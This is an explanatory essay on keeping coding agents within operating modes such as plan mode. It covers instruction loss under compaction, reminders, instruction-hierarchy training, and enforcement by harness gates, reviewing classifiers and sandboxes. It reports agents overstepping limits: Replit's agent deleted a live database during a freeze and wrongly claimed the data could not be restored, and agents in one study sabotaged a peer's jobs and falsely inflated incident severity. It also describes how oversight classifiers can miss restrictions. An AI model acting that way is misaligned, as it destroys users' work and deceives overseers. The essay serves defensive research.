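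Compaction could cause other mode errors. In *CompAct-Bench*, summaries sometimes presented tentative findings as settled. A summary that made the same mistake about a proposed plan could turn "awaiting approval" into "approved", and the agent would then see an approval the user never gave. A summary could also keep a ban on editing after the user had lifted it, so the agent would keep planning when it should be editing.

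### Where an instruction has to be to survive

Chen gave three models the same rules in four ways. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was in the agent's memory, and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

Codex and Claude Code announce a mode change by appending a message to the context. Compaction replaces that part of the context with a summary, which may omit the mode instruction.

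An instruction's position in the conversation also affects whether the summary keeps it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on tool-using sessions, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent of the instructions from the start of the history, 57 percent of those from the middle and 80 percent of those from the end. The request for a summary comes directly after the history, so the researchers attribute the difference to an instruction's distance from that request. When they halved the history, the share kept rose to 59 percent at the start and 70 percent in the middle but hardly changed at the end.

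A user who turns on plan mode at the beginning of a long investigation therefore has less protection than one who turns it on shortly before compaction. A harness that keeps only recent messages deletes the early instruction entirely but keeps the later one. Chen found no violations with a method that always kept the oldest turn, but that would help only if the current mode instruction was in that turn.

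Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive by changing its wording or repeating it. In the same kind of session, calling an instruction "an important constraint" raised its survival from 24.4 to 38.3 percent. Repetition also helped, but most of the gain came in the first ten repetitions and almost none after about thirty. In the stitched chats, explicitly asking the model to preserve every lasting constraint in its summary had a larger effect. Survival rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for a Qwen model, though most of the instructions still disappeared.

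### Pinning the mode

A more reliable solution is pinning, in which the harness stores the rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. In Chen's tests, pinning returned violations to zero for all seven models. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, which is negligible in a session long enough to need compaction.

Pinning did not make the agents refuse permitted work. With pinning, they completed 99 percent of requests that resembled the forbidden ones but stayed within the rules, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in its original place.

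Pinning requires choosing what to keep, and a user's limits may be scattered across a long conversation. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the harness placed after the summary. Between 90 and 95 percent of the constraints survived, and the agents chose the compliant answer in 93 to 96 percent of multiple-choice tests. The small model recognised limits on actions least reliably, and 88 percent of them survived.

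An operating mode doesn't need this step because the harness already stores the mode as a variable. After each compaction, the harness can insert the instruction for the current mode. This discards hardly any earlier computation, since compaction already requires building a new context. But the pinned text has to change whenever the mode does. If a harness pinned "do not edit any files" as a permanent constraint, it would keep restoring the ban after the user had approved the plan.

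Pinning guarantees only that the model receives the instruction, and the agent in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted email even then.

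## Keeping the mode in force by prompting and training

A mode instruction can lose its effect over time, be overridden by a newer request or be left out of a summary. Developers can make each of these failures less likely by changing what the model reads or how they train it. None of these measures disables the edit tool, so compliance still depends on the model.

| Measure | What the developer does | Mode errors it addresses |
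|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Has the harness repeat the current mode instruction during the session | Missing or outdated mode text; overridden mode |
| Rules of precedence | Writes into the mode text what to do when a later request conflicts with it | Overridden mode; assumed release |
| Lists of actions | Names the actions that the mode allows and forbids | Misread scope |
| Separate presentation | Stores the mode text outside the dialogue and adds it to every request | Missing or outdated mode text; lingering restriction; misreported mode |
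| Training | Rewards the model for following the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions | Overridden mode; assumed release |

### Reminders and the level at which drift settles

Claude Code repeats its plan mode instruction during a session, and Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before an agent reaches the safe turn depth. If compliance falls steadily between reminders, a reminder only delays the failure, but if it levels off, regular reminders might keep it at a higher level.

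Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. They compared each tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the same conversation. At each turn they measured the divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

D = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, and p(y) is the reference model's. D is zero when the two agree completely. The researchers then described how D changes from one turn to the next:

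Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The term g is the systematic change, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. Drift settles where the expected change is zero.

Suppose g(D) = 2 − 0.5D, and ignore the random variation. Starting from zero, D rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and approaches 4. If a reminder at every turn subtracts 1, D settles at 2 instead. If the reminder comes only every fifth turn, D averages 3.6, because half of a reminder's remaining effect disappears with each turn. In this model, occasional reminders lower D only slightly unless each one has a large effect or wears off slowly.

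In one of two experiments, Dongre and colleagues had three models play customers with a fixed goal in simulated shopping and airline conversations, with reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7. With these reminders, the models' average divergence fell by 6 to 12 percent, and a judging model's ratings of their replies rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

In the other, models rewrote a passage over eight turns, with reminders at turns 3 and 6. The rules required three bullet points, a formal tone and a limited length, while the user kept asking for a more personal style. The researchers fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change in D from turn to turn, which gives −a/b as the level where D settles. Reminders lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

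These estimates are weak, since eight turns give only seven changes to fit. They also conflict with the theory, which requires the distance from the settling level to be multiplied each turn by a factor, 1 + b, between 0 and 1. The fitted factor was below zero for both Llama models, with and without reminders. For the smaller model with reminders it was −1.44, which would make D swing further above and below the settling level each turn. For the larger model it was close to zero, as it would be if D varied at random around a fixed average. The experiment therefore suggests that drift did not build up over eight turns, but it does not show that anything pulled it back.

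Divergence is also a poor substitute for a count of violations. Two models can differ greatly in wording while both obey plan mode, and a model can occasionally make a forbidden edit even when the average divergence is small.

### Repeating a plan to coding agents

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested reminders on agents that repair software. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The study covers 21,120 runs with four models and eight versions of the instructions. In one version, the harness repeated the plan every five steps.

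The researchers scored each run on the share of phases it covered, the share it began in the right order, and how far it kept to the phases in the plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits skips two of the four phases. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is about 0.63.

All four models solved more issues when the plan was repeated, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. Better compliance therefore can't explain the whole gain. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from doing irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated directories. Even with reminders, DeepSeek-R1's compliance averaged only 0.42 in the runs where it did not solve the issue.

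This is the closest published test of repeated instructions in a coding agent, but plan mode is harder to follow because the agent must leave out the patch. The researchers tested plans that omitted reproduction or validation, but none that omitted patching, which they considered essential to a repair. They also found that habit can override the written order, since Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first when the plan put patching before reproduction. An agent with an equally strong habit of finishing repairs might patch the code in plan mode however often the harness reminded it not to.

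### What reminders cost

Without compaction, a 100-token reminder every five steps adds 10,000 tokens to the context over 500 steps. Because the harness re-sends the context at each step, the model receives about 2.5 million reminder tokens in total. Caching makes most of these tokens cheap, but the reminders still take up room in the context window and may trigger compaction sooner.

Extra instructions can also distract an agent. When Liu and colleagues added an initial phase to the plan for running the project's existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues. The researchers suspect the lengthy test output drew it away from the bug. A reminder is much shorter than a test log, but the risk of distraction is still a reason to limit it to the current mode and its main rules.

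The most serious risk is that a reminder contradicts a newer instruction. In the rewriting experiment, the user asked for a personal anecdote, and the reminder then restored the formal tone. Dongre and colleagues counted the anecdote as drift, which was fair because the system prompt made the original rules mandatory on every turn. In an ordinary conversation, the same reminder would have overridden the request of a user who had changed their mind.

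The danger with operating modes is that a reminder may be out of date just after a switch. If a scheduled reminder that plan mode is on arrives after the user approves the plan, an obedient agent will go back to planning. The harness can avoid this by reading the stored mode each time it writes a reminder. But reminders can't correct a stored mode that is wrong, for example because the user pressed the mode key once too often.

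### Writing down which instruction wins

Repeating an instruction doesn't tell the model what to do when something else in the context contradicts it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, studied such a conflict in 40 small Python projects. Each project had an instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The file specified one coding convention, but all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for progress messages in a project that had moved to `logging`.

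Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project. Each feature required four or five choices between the two conventions. The researchers ran every project twice per agent, both with and without one sentence in the user's instruction file, for 320 runs. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagreed, and to report the inconsistencies it found.

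| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the instruction file or the code | File 90.1%, code 4.2% | Code 91.4% |
| Claude Code runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex runs that reported the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 89.4% | 100% |

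Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time but usually followed the outdated file anyway. Codex's rewrites were more damaging, and the project's original tests failed after 17 of the 20.

Xu and Wu attribute the models' following the instruction file over the code to how each is delivered. The harness presents the file as an instruction, whereas the code reaches the model as tool output, which developers train models to give less weight. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it separately, because the researchers never delivered the file as tool output or the code as an instruction. Emphasis doesn't explain the result, because Codex followed the file even more often than Claude Code did, although Claude Code introduces the file with a demand in capital letters that the model follow it and Codex doesn't.

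The extra sentence probably worked because it addressed exactly the conflict the agent faced. Rank can't explain the effect, because the harness put the sentence in the same message as the project's file, and recency can't either, because the sentence came first. Ozer and Nti saw a similar effect when one sentence about a faulty test ended the cheating in their experiment.

Mode instructions that must take priority over later requests should therefore mention those requests explicitly. They should tell the agent to answer any request for an edit with a plan, and state what ends the mode.

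OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)* revises Codex's plan mode instructions so that only a developer message can end the mode. The previous wording also mentioned that a developer message could end it, but kept the mode on until the agent was "explicitly instructed otherwise", which an order from the user might seem to satisfy. Under the revised instructions, a user who types "go ahead" does not end plan mode.

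The revision also lists examples to keep the agent from misreading what the mode allows. The agent may run tests that write to caches but not a formatter that rewrites files. It should hold back from any unlisted action that would reasonably count as "doing the work" rather than planning it. OpenAI has not published a comparison of violation rates before and after the change.

The stale-file experiment also shows that agents don't always follow a written rule. Even with the sentence in place, 8.6 percent of choices did not follow the code, and for Codex the share was 11.7 percent. The conflict was over coding conventions, so the experiment involved no forbidden action and no user pressing the agents to take one.

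### Presenting the mode afresh at every turn

A harness can also keep standing instructions outside the dialogue. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces REA, a system designed for long chats with small models. Pinning restores chosen text after a compaction, while REA rebuilds the context on every turn. It keeps lasting instructions, such as a limit of 200 words on all future answers, in one store and past exchanges in another.

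REA uses fixed rules and a small classifier to check whether each new user message contains a lasting instruction. If so, it adds the message to the instruction store. It also scores each past exchange for similarity to the new message. It includes the closest matches in full, compresses the model's replies in moderately similar exchanges, and leaves out the rest. It puts the lasting instructions at the front regardless of topic.

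On a benchmark of conversations with more than 60 turns, responses produced with REA scored 7.36 out of 10 from a judging model, compared with 6.32 when the full history was supplied. REA also cut the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds. On two-turn conversations, it made no real difference to quality. Without the instruction store, REA's score for following lasting instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95.

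Much of that drop may come from instructions that were missing altogether. Without the store, REA leaves out an old instruction whenever the new topic has little in common with it. The comparison therefore shows that always including the instruction helps, but it gives little evidence on whether presenting the instruction separately at the front works better than leaving it in its original place in a full history.

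REA would need one change to handle modes. The rule for updating its instruction store is

new store = old store ∪ new instruction

This rule only adds text to the store, so after two mode switches the store would hold two bans on editing and a notice lifting the first, just as an ordinary context would. When the mode changes, the harness should replace the old mode's text with the new mode's text.

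A coding agent's harness could place the current mode text at the end of each request and leave it out of the saved history. The provider could still reuse nearly all of its earlier computation, and outdated mode announcements would no longer pile up. The agent's earlier edits would remain in the history, though, so the model could still imitate them.

### Training models to rank instructions

Prompting works better if the model already gives mode text more weight than an ordinary request. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed training models to do this. They argued that models were open to attack because they gave text from strangers the same priority as the developer's instructions. Their hierarchy ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output.

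"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of training example for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first kind splits a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into compatible instructions, places them at different levels of authority and trains the model to satisfy all of them. The second kind contains conflicting instructions and trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. After training, defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63 percent. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, improved by more than 30 percent, although the training data contained none. The trained model also refused some harmless requests.

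OpenAI later added a developer rank between system and user, and continued this training with reinforcement learning. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used simple tasks that a program could grade, such as answering only in valid JSON. An attacking model wrote lower-ranking messages designed to make the trained model fail, and revised them based on the trained model's answers. Some tasks penalised needless refusals. The table gives GPT-5-Mini's scores before and after the training.

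| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user message | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user message | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

Conflicts between developer and user are the most relevant to Codex, where a developer message announces plan mode and the user may ask for an edit. The training cut failures on these conflicts from 17 to 5 percent but slightly reduced the quality of ordinary chat. The tests were built around conflicts, so the 5 percent figure does not estimate how often an agent would edit in plan mode.

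Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out a looser ranking. It gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude), then to users, but adds that this is "not a strict hierarchy". It also asks Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behavior than about those that restrict it. If Claude applied this to modes, it would be more likely to accept that plan mode had started than that it had ended. This should make unwanted edits rarer, but Claude might keep following restrictions after the mode had ended, particularly if the notice that it had ended arrived in the user's turn and Claude doubted its origin.

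### Why rank does not settle which mode is current

In the running example, the context at the last step holds three mode messages: plan mode on, plan mode over, plan mode on again. The harness wrote all three, so they have the same rank. Guo and colleagues state the ranking rule formally, and it shows the problem clearly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i's instructions allow, then

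Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, or Bᵢ₋₁ if that intersection is empty

Under this rule, a user's request for an edit in plan mode has no effect because the developer message has already excluded every response that edits a file. But the rule gives each role a single set of allowed responses and has no variable for time.

Suppose a developer sends "do not edit" and then "you may edit". The second message permits edits without requiring them, so only responses without edits satisfy both messages, and the ban would never end. If the developer instead ordered an edit in the second message, no response could satisfy both, and the rule would discard the developer's instructions altogether.

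The order of messages therefore needs its own rule. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts the earlier message or makes it irrelevant. This rule correctly leaves plan mode on in the running example. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

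The rule about later messages also depends on the harness using roles consistently. If the harness puts the plan mode instruction in a user message, a later user request such as "Fix the second test too" could count as superseding it. If it puts the instruction in a developer message but gives the user's approval only as a tool result, the approval has too little authority to end plan mode. Compaction can also put instructions out of order, as when the harness places the current mode instruction before a summary that quotes an older one.

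Researchers are still refining the ranking of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels and penalises severe violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training pairs made from two text-processing instructions, and a program produces the response to each. A fifth level could give mode text its own rank, but two mode messages would still share that rank.

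Developers could instead train directly on mode changes, using sessions that contain several mode announcements in varying order and rewarding the agent for following the latest. They can also make the order explicit by numbering the mode messages, as in Mouseli and Moayedi's rerun of the file-lock task. Each message could also state that it replaces all earlier ones.

### A lower rate of violations

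Each of these measures changes the probability that the model will choose a forbidden action. Suppose better prompting and training halve the risk of a violation from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent per step. Over 500 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation would fall only from about 92 to 71 percent.

A measured rate also applies only to conditions like those of the test. A new model, a longer history or a more tempting task can change it, and neither the mode text nor the training limits how high it can go.

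## Modes enforced by the harness, and what enforcement cannot reach

A harness can also enforce a mode by deciding which of the model's requests take effect. In the running example, the user has switched back to plan mode, the agent has found the cause of the second failing test, and the model is about to change the function. The harness can withhold the edit tool, check each call before running it, have another model review the call, or run commands within limits set by the operating system.

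### Leaving forbidden tools out

When the user turns on plan mode, the harness can send the model only the tools for reading and searching. With no edit tool to call, the model writes a plan. If it calls the edit tool anyway, perhaps because it used that tool for an earlier repair, the harness returns an error.

In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool makes the harness remove that tool from the model's context, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. If the user adds the rule during a session, the model can't use the tool from its next call on. This method has little overhead, except that changing the tool list discards cached computation. But unless the harness also explains the mode, the model has no information about why the tool is missing or for how long.

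Removing an agent's edit tool does not stop it from changing files if it keeps a shell. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested Claude Code on 100 software repair tasks under three conditions: with its usual tools, with the file-editing tools removed but the shell available, and with a single tool for executing code. The share of tasks it solved differed by less than three percentage points. A repair requires changing files, so without the editing tools the agent must have changed them through the shell or through code it wrote.

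To enforce plan mode this way, the harness has to withhold or restrict every tool that can write. This can be fully effective, since agents in FORGE-Bench never crossed a limit when no forbidden action was available.

### Checking each call

With a permission gate, the edit tool stays on the list and the model can call it, but the harness checks each call against the stored mode before running it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a guide for developers building agents on the same software as Claude Code, gives the order of the checks as of May 2026. The harness first runs any scripts the user has attached, then looks for a deny rule, applies the mode, looks for an allow rule, and finally asks a person or the developer's own program.

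In the running example, no script or deny rule mentions the file. But plan mode permits only read-only tools, so the harness refuses the edit and returns an error to the model. The harness checks the stored mode when the call is made, so a long context or an incomplete summary doesn't affect the result. If the user changes modes in Claude Code while a review is pending, the harness discards the verdict if the new mode would not have required the review.

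A gate can allow exceptions that a tool list can't, such as permission to edit only the plan file. It works best when it's clear from a call what the call will do. An edit call names one file, but a shell command can do almost anything. Claude Code therefore treats a fixed set of commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, as read-only, and asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command.

Each refusal wastes a step, and each question interrupts the user. Asking may restrain an agent, and Qu and colleagues suggested this as a reason for OpenHands' low rate of overeager actions, but people tire of answering. Products differ in what they tell the model after a refusal. In Claude Code, a user who refuses a call can attach a comment, which the model receives as the reason. If the user refuses without a comment, the agent stops its turn.

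### Asking a second model

Suppose the agent tries to run the second test again. The command isn't in the read-only set, and it's hard to write a fixed rule for whether running it fits plan mode. The harness can send the proposed command and part of the session to a second model, which approves or blocks the command. If the second model blocks it, the agent receives a reason.

Claude Code's reviewing model, called the classifier, is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It does not receive the results of those calls.

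A classifier that reviews the agent's actions can enforce limits that nobody has written as a rule. Anthropic explains that if the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the restriction from the session each time, so the restriction can be lost if compaction deletes it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

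Reviews also take time and computation. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), a study of agents that share equipment, a reviewing model added 10 to 30 calls per run at a median of 0.82 seconds each, or roughly 8 to 25 seconds in total. In auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions in place of the user, Claude Code reduces this overhead by skipping the review for reads and for ordinary edits in the project folder.

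### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox restricts a command once it has started. When the agent runs the second test in a read-only sandbox, the test program can read the source code, but the operating system blocks any write to a protected file. The harness therefore does not have to predict what the command will do.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex's limits also apply to programs that a command starts, such as test runners and package managers. The enforcement mechanism depends on the operating system, with Seatbelt used on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, for example. OpenAI advises Linux users to install bubblewrap first.

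The main drawback is that harmless programs can fail when they need to write. The model then receives an ordinary error, which it could mistake for a fault in the project. Codex's opening message about the sandbox reduces that risk.

| Method | What it stops in the running example | Main cost | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving tools out | Calls to the edit tool | Discarded cache; no exception for a plan file | That the tool is missing |
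| Permission gate | Edits to any file except the plan | Wasted steps and interruptions | That the harness refused, and sometimes why |
| Reviewing model | Commands that it judges to break the limit | An extra model call and a delay | A reason, or the rule that applied |
| Sandbox | Writes to protected files by any command | Failures in programs that need to write | An error, unless the harness explains the limits |

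### Claude Code and Codex in 2026

By November 2026, Claude Code's plan mode blocked edits until the user approved the plan. Approval also changed the mode, and the user could choose to review each edit by hand or let the agent continue in auto mode.

Claude Code handles shell commands differently because the agent needs some of them to investigate. If auto mode is available and the user has kept the default settings, the classifier reviews the commands. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside its read-only set.

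In interactive terminal sessions where the user can bypass permission checks, Claude Code doesn't guarantee that edits are blocked, and most planning commands run without a classifier check or a prompt to the user. This exception would probably cover Ronacher's sessions today, since he granted all permissions. For such a user, plan mode still depends largely on the instructions the model reads.

Anthropic draws the same distinction in its permissions documentation, where it writes that rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Text in a prompt or a project's instruction file influences what the model attempts but doesn't change what the harness allows.

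In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommended Codex's read-only mode for users who want to chat or plan without making changes. In this mode, Codex can read files and answer questions, but needs approval to edit files, run commands or use the network. A separate setting controls whether Codex can request approval. If the user turns these requests off, the same sandbox limits Codex to reading.

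OpenAI also limits how its own staff use Codex. OpenAI (2026) published a configuration that permits two sandbox modes, one read-only and one that allows writing in the project folder, but not unrestricted access. Administrators set these requirements and users can't override them, so choosing a more permissive mode by mistake has limited consequences.

Cursor appears to have moved in the same direction. In the forum post *Better access management when agent in different mode*, the user Arya_Bhatt reported persuading the agent to write files in plan mode and asked for limits outside the model. A reply said that plan mode would now edit only Markdown files. That lets the agent write its plan, but would also let it change any project documentation written in Markdown.

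### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database even though its user, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin lost records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it.

The freeze was a mode set by written instructions. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, counted eleven all-caps warnings among the instructions the agent ignored. When questioned afterwards, the agent said it had violated the instructions and panicked, but this is weak evidence of whether it had registered the freeze when it acted.

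According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent could reach the live data because Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running the application. The report adds that the application was a demonstration, but that the deleted data was real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced two changes that address different parts of the failure. One was to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which Masad said would prevent the problem "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. The separation was in beta when Digital Watch published *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's *Development and production* now says that the editor keeps using the development database after a user publishes an application, so later development changes don't directly alter live data.

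This separation applies whether or not the user has declared a freeze, so it is not a mode. It would have protected the live data even if the agent had misunderstood every instruction, but it would not have stopped the unauthorised code changes that SaaStr also described. Masad said Replit was working on a mode for planning and chat only to address those. Replit also improved its system for restoring lost data.

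### A planner without write tools

OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, originally had a plan mode that the model entered and left by calling tools. Its developer, Bui, reports in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) that the agent sometimes failed to leave plan mode, and the session then stayed read-only until a person intervened. Enforcement made this lingering restriction worse, because the agent could not edit even after it should have been free to.

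Bui replaced the switch with a separate planning agent. The main agent starts the planner, which has tools for reading the project but none for editing it. The planner studies the code, writes a plan to a file and returns the file's location. The main agent shows the plan to the user, who can approve it or ask for changes. Since the planner ends when its work is done, nothing has to switch it out of plan mode.

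The planner also starts with a fresh context. In the running example, it would not see the first repair, so it would have no earlier edit to imitate. But it knows only what the main agent passes on about the user's request.

This design shifts part of the problem to the main agent, which keeps its write tools throughout and so still has to hand over the planning and wait for approval before editing. OpenDev has other safeguards, including approval prompts, but lacking write tools restrains only the planner. Bui gives no failure rates for either design. Like the spreadsheet agents that Kumar and colleagues split in two, OpenDev is evidence that developers found a separate planner easier to manage, but it doesn't show how much safer a separate planner is.

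### When a written ban worked

Yang and colleagues also tested a ban stated only in the prompt. Codex had no setting to disable its dedicated file-editing tool, so in two of the three conditions they told the agent not to use it. In 110 logs of software repairs, the tool made 344 file changes when the agents were free to use it, 7 when they were supposed to edit only through the shell, and 4 when they were supposed to use only the code-execution tool.

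The researchers report that both leaks were below 1 percent, presumably of all tool calls, because 7 is about 2 percent of 344. The ban was very effective by either measure.

However, this ban was easy to obey because the agents could still edit files by another method and finish the task. Plan mode forbids the edit itself, so obeying it means leaving the test broken. The count also covers only registered uses of the banned tool, so it would be a poor test of plan mode because it misses edits made through the shell. The result supports using text to choose between permitted methods, but it is much weaker evidence for using text to forbid an outcome that the agent has reason to pursue.

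### Restricting resources without preventing false reports

Kanchi's study separates the effect of having a tool from the effect of a prompt that suggests using it. Two agents shared a system, and each was responsible for preparing its own software release. Each agent's tools could also cancel or restart the other's jobs. Kanchi varied whether the agents' rewards depended on beating each other, whether the prompt listed interference as an option, and whether it stated what the interference would achieve.

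The table shows how many of 52 runs in each condition included interference.

| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option not listed, any reward or payoff information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed; separate rewards; effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed; separate rewards; effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed; competing rewards; effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
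| Listed; competing rewards; effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent interfered when the prompt didn't list the option, even though the tool was always available. This result is less certain for GLM-5 because it returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of the conditions where the option wasn't listed. The pattern suggests that a harness can reduce violations partly by not listing forbidden actions. For example, a plan-mode prompt that lists "apply the fix" as a possible next step could lead the agent to make the edit that the prompt was meant to prevent.

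Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 smaller tests. But about 88 percent of their stated reasons concerned harm or fairness, and only about 28 percent concerned whose resource it was. This matters for modes because an edit in plan mode often harms nobody, so a model that holds back only from harmful actions might still make it.

Kanchi then tested enforcement in a second setting, where two agents handled security incidents and competed for a shared slot. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek in 24. Both a fixed check and a reviewing model blocked every such action. The other agent's avoidable missed deadlines fell from 15 and 14 to at most one. The fixed check was guaranteed to block every violation because it refused exactly the actions that the study counted as violations.

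Neither defence stopped an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident to get the slot. This happened five times in 240 runs with enforcement, and one of the false reports caused the other agent to miss its deadline. Each report concerned the agent's own incident, so none broke the limits on whose resources an agent could touch. A check could have caught them only with access to the incident's actual severity.

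### Turning written rules into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that tries to enforce rules written in ordinary language. Language models read a project's instruction file and write a small program for each rule. Some programs intercept shell commands before they run. Others inspect the changed code or the connections between its parts, then report what the agent needs to correct.

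Sharma tested the system on 300 software repairs in 12 projects. With executable checks, the agent's final changes broke none of the checked rules in 88.3 percent of tasks, compared with 67.0 percent with written instructions alone. In a third version, in which another model criticised the agent's work, the figure was 50.3 percent. The agents with executable checks also resolved slightly more issues than those with instructions alone, 57.3 against 53.0 percent.

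The comparison favours the checks, because the same programs gave the agent feedback and judged the result. Human reviewers agreed with about 83 percent of a sample of the violations that the programs found in existing code, so roughly one in six was a false alarm. Enforcement also raised the average time per task from 328 to 422 seconds.

ContextCov produced 788 checks, of which 93 (12 percent) concerned rules that depend on the meaning of the code, such as a rule that a component should not use another component's stored data. For these rules, ContextCov asks a model and issues a warning instead of blocking the change. Sharma generated the instruction files from existing documentation and settings for automated checks, so the share may be higher among rules that people write for themselves.

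### The argument for putting modes in the harness

These systems support a general argument for enforcing modes outside the model:

1. An operating mode limits which actions an agent may take.
2. The agent acts by sending tool calls through the harness.
3. The harness stores the current mode, so it can compare each call with that mode.
4. A comparison made in ordinary code does not weaken as the context grows or when a summary loses text.
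5. Prompting and training lower the rate of violations but have not reliably brought it to zero.
6. The harness should therefore enforce the mode instead of leaving it to the model.

Strong evidence supports the claim about prompting and training. The claim about ordinary code also holds, but it doesn't cover a reviewing model that works out the mode by reading the session.

The claim that the harness sees every action is only partly true, because the harness receives the request to run a command but does not observe everything the command does afterwards. A sandbox can control some of those later effects. The weakest claim is that the harness can compare each call with the mode, since this requires information about both what the call will do and what the mode forbids.

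Plan mode is hard to enforce when the agent needs to run tests. The user wants the agent to confirm that the second test fails, but running it may write caches or reports. A gate that allows the test command also allows those writes, while a sandbox that forbids all writes may make the test fail because it can't write files.

One solution is to let the test write to a temporary layer over the project and then discard that layer. Yang and colleagues' research harness used such layers to keep one agent's changes from reaching the next. Discarding the layer protects the project's files but would not undo a test's changes to a remote database.

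"Draft but do not send" is easier to enforce if sending an email has its own tool, because the harness can remove that tool and keep the one for drafting. It is harder if the agent also controls a browser, because the harness must recognise which click sends the message. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to limit agents' authority, argues that a restriction has to mean the same thing whichever route the agent takes. It also points out that approval can change while an action is waiting. If a message is already queued when the user turns on draft mode, the harness has to hold the queue as well as block new calls.

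"Advise only" can mean that the agent may write to the user but may not use any tool that changes anything. A harness can enforce that reading. The distinction between writing and acting is less clear when a message itself triggers an action, and Claude Code's classifier by default blocks comments that act as commands to deployment software. If "advise only" also means that the agent must leave the decision to the user, a harness can't use a tool list to detect whether the agent's advice has become pressure.

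A rule that a tutor must not give the answer is harder to enforce, because the tutor would break it in the text of its reply. The harness could withhold the answer sheet, but the model may be able to solve the exercise itself. A filter for the exact answer would miss a hint that gives it away, and might block a useful example. Judging whether a hint goes too far requires a model that understands the exercise, either the tutor itself or a reviewer.

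### Helpers and mistaken users

Many agents start subagents to handle part of a task. Restricting a planning agent has little value if it can start a subagent without the same restriction. In May 2026, Anthropic's guide also warned that if the parent agent is in a mode that approves edits or bypasses checks, its subagents inherit that mode, and developers can't override it for an individual subagent. A subagent meant only to read could then have permission to write.

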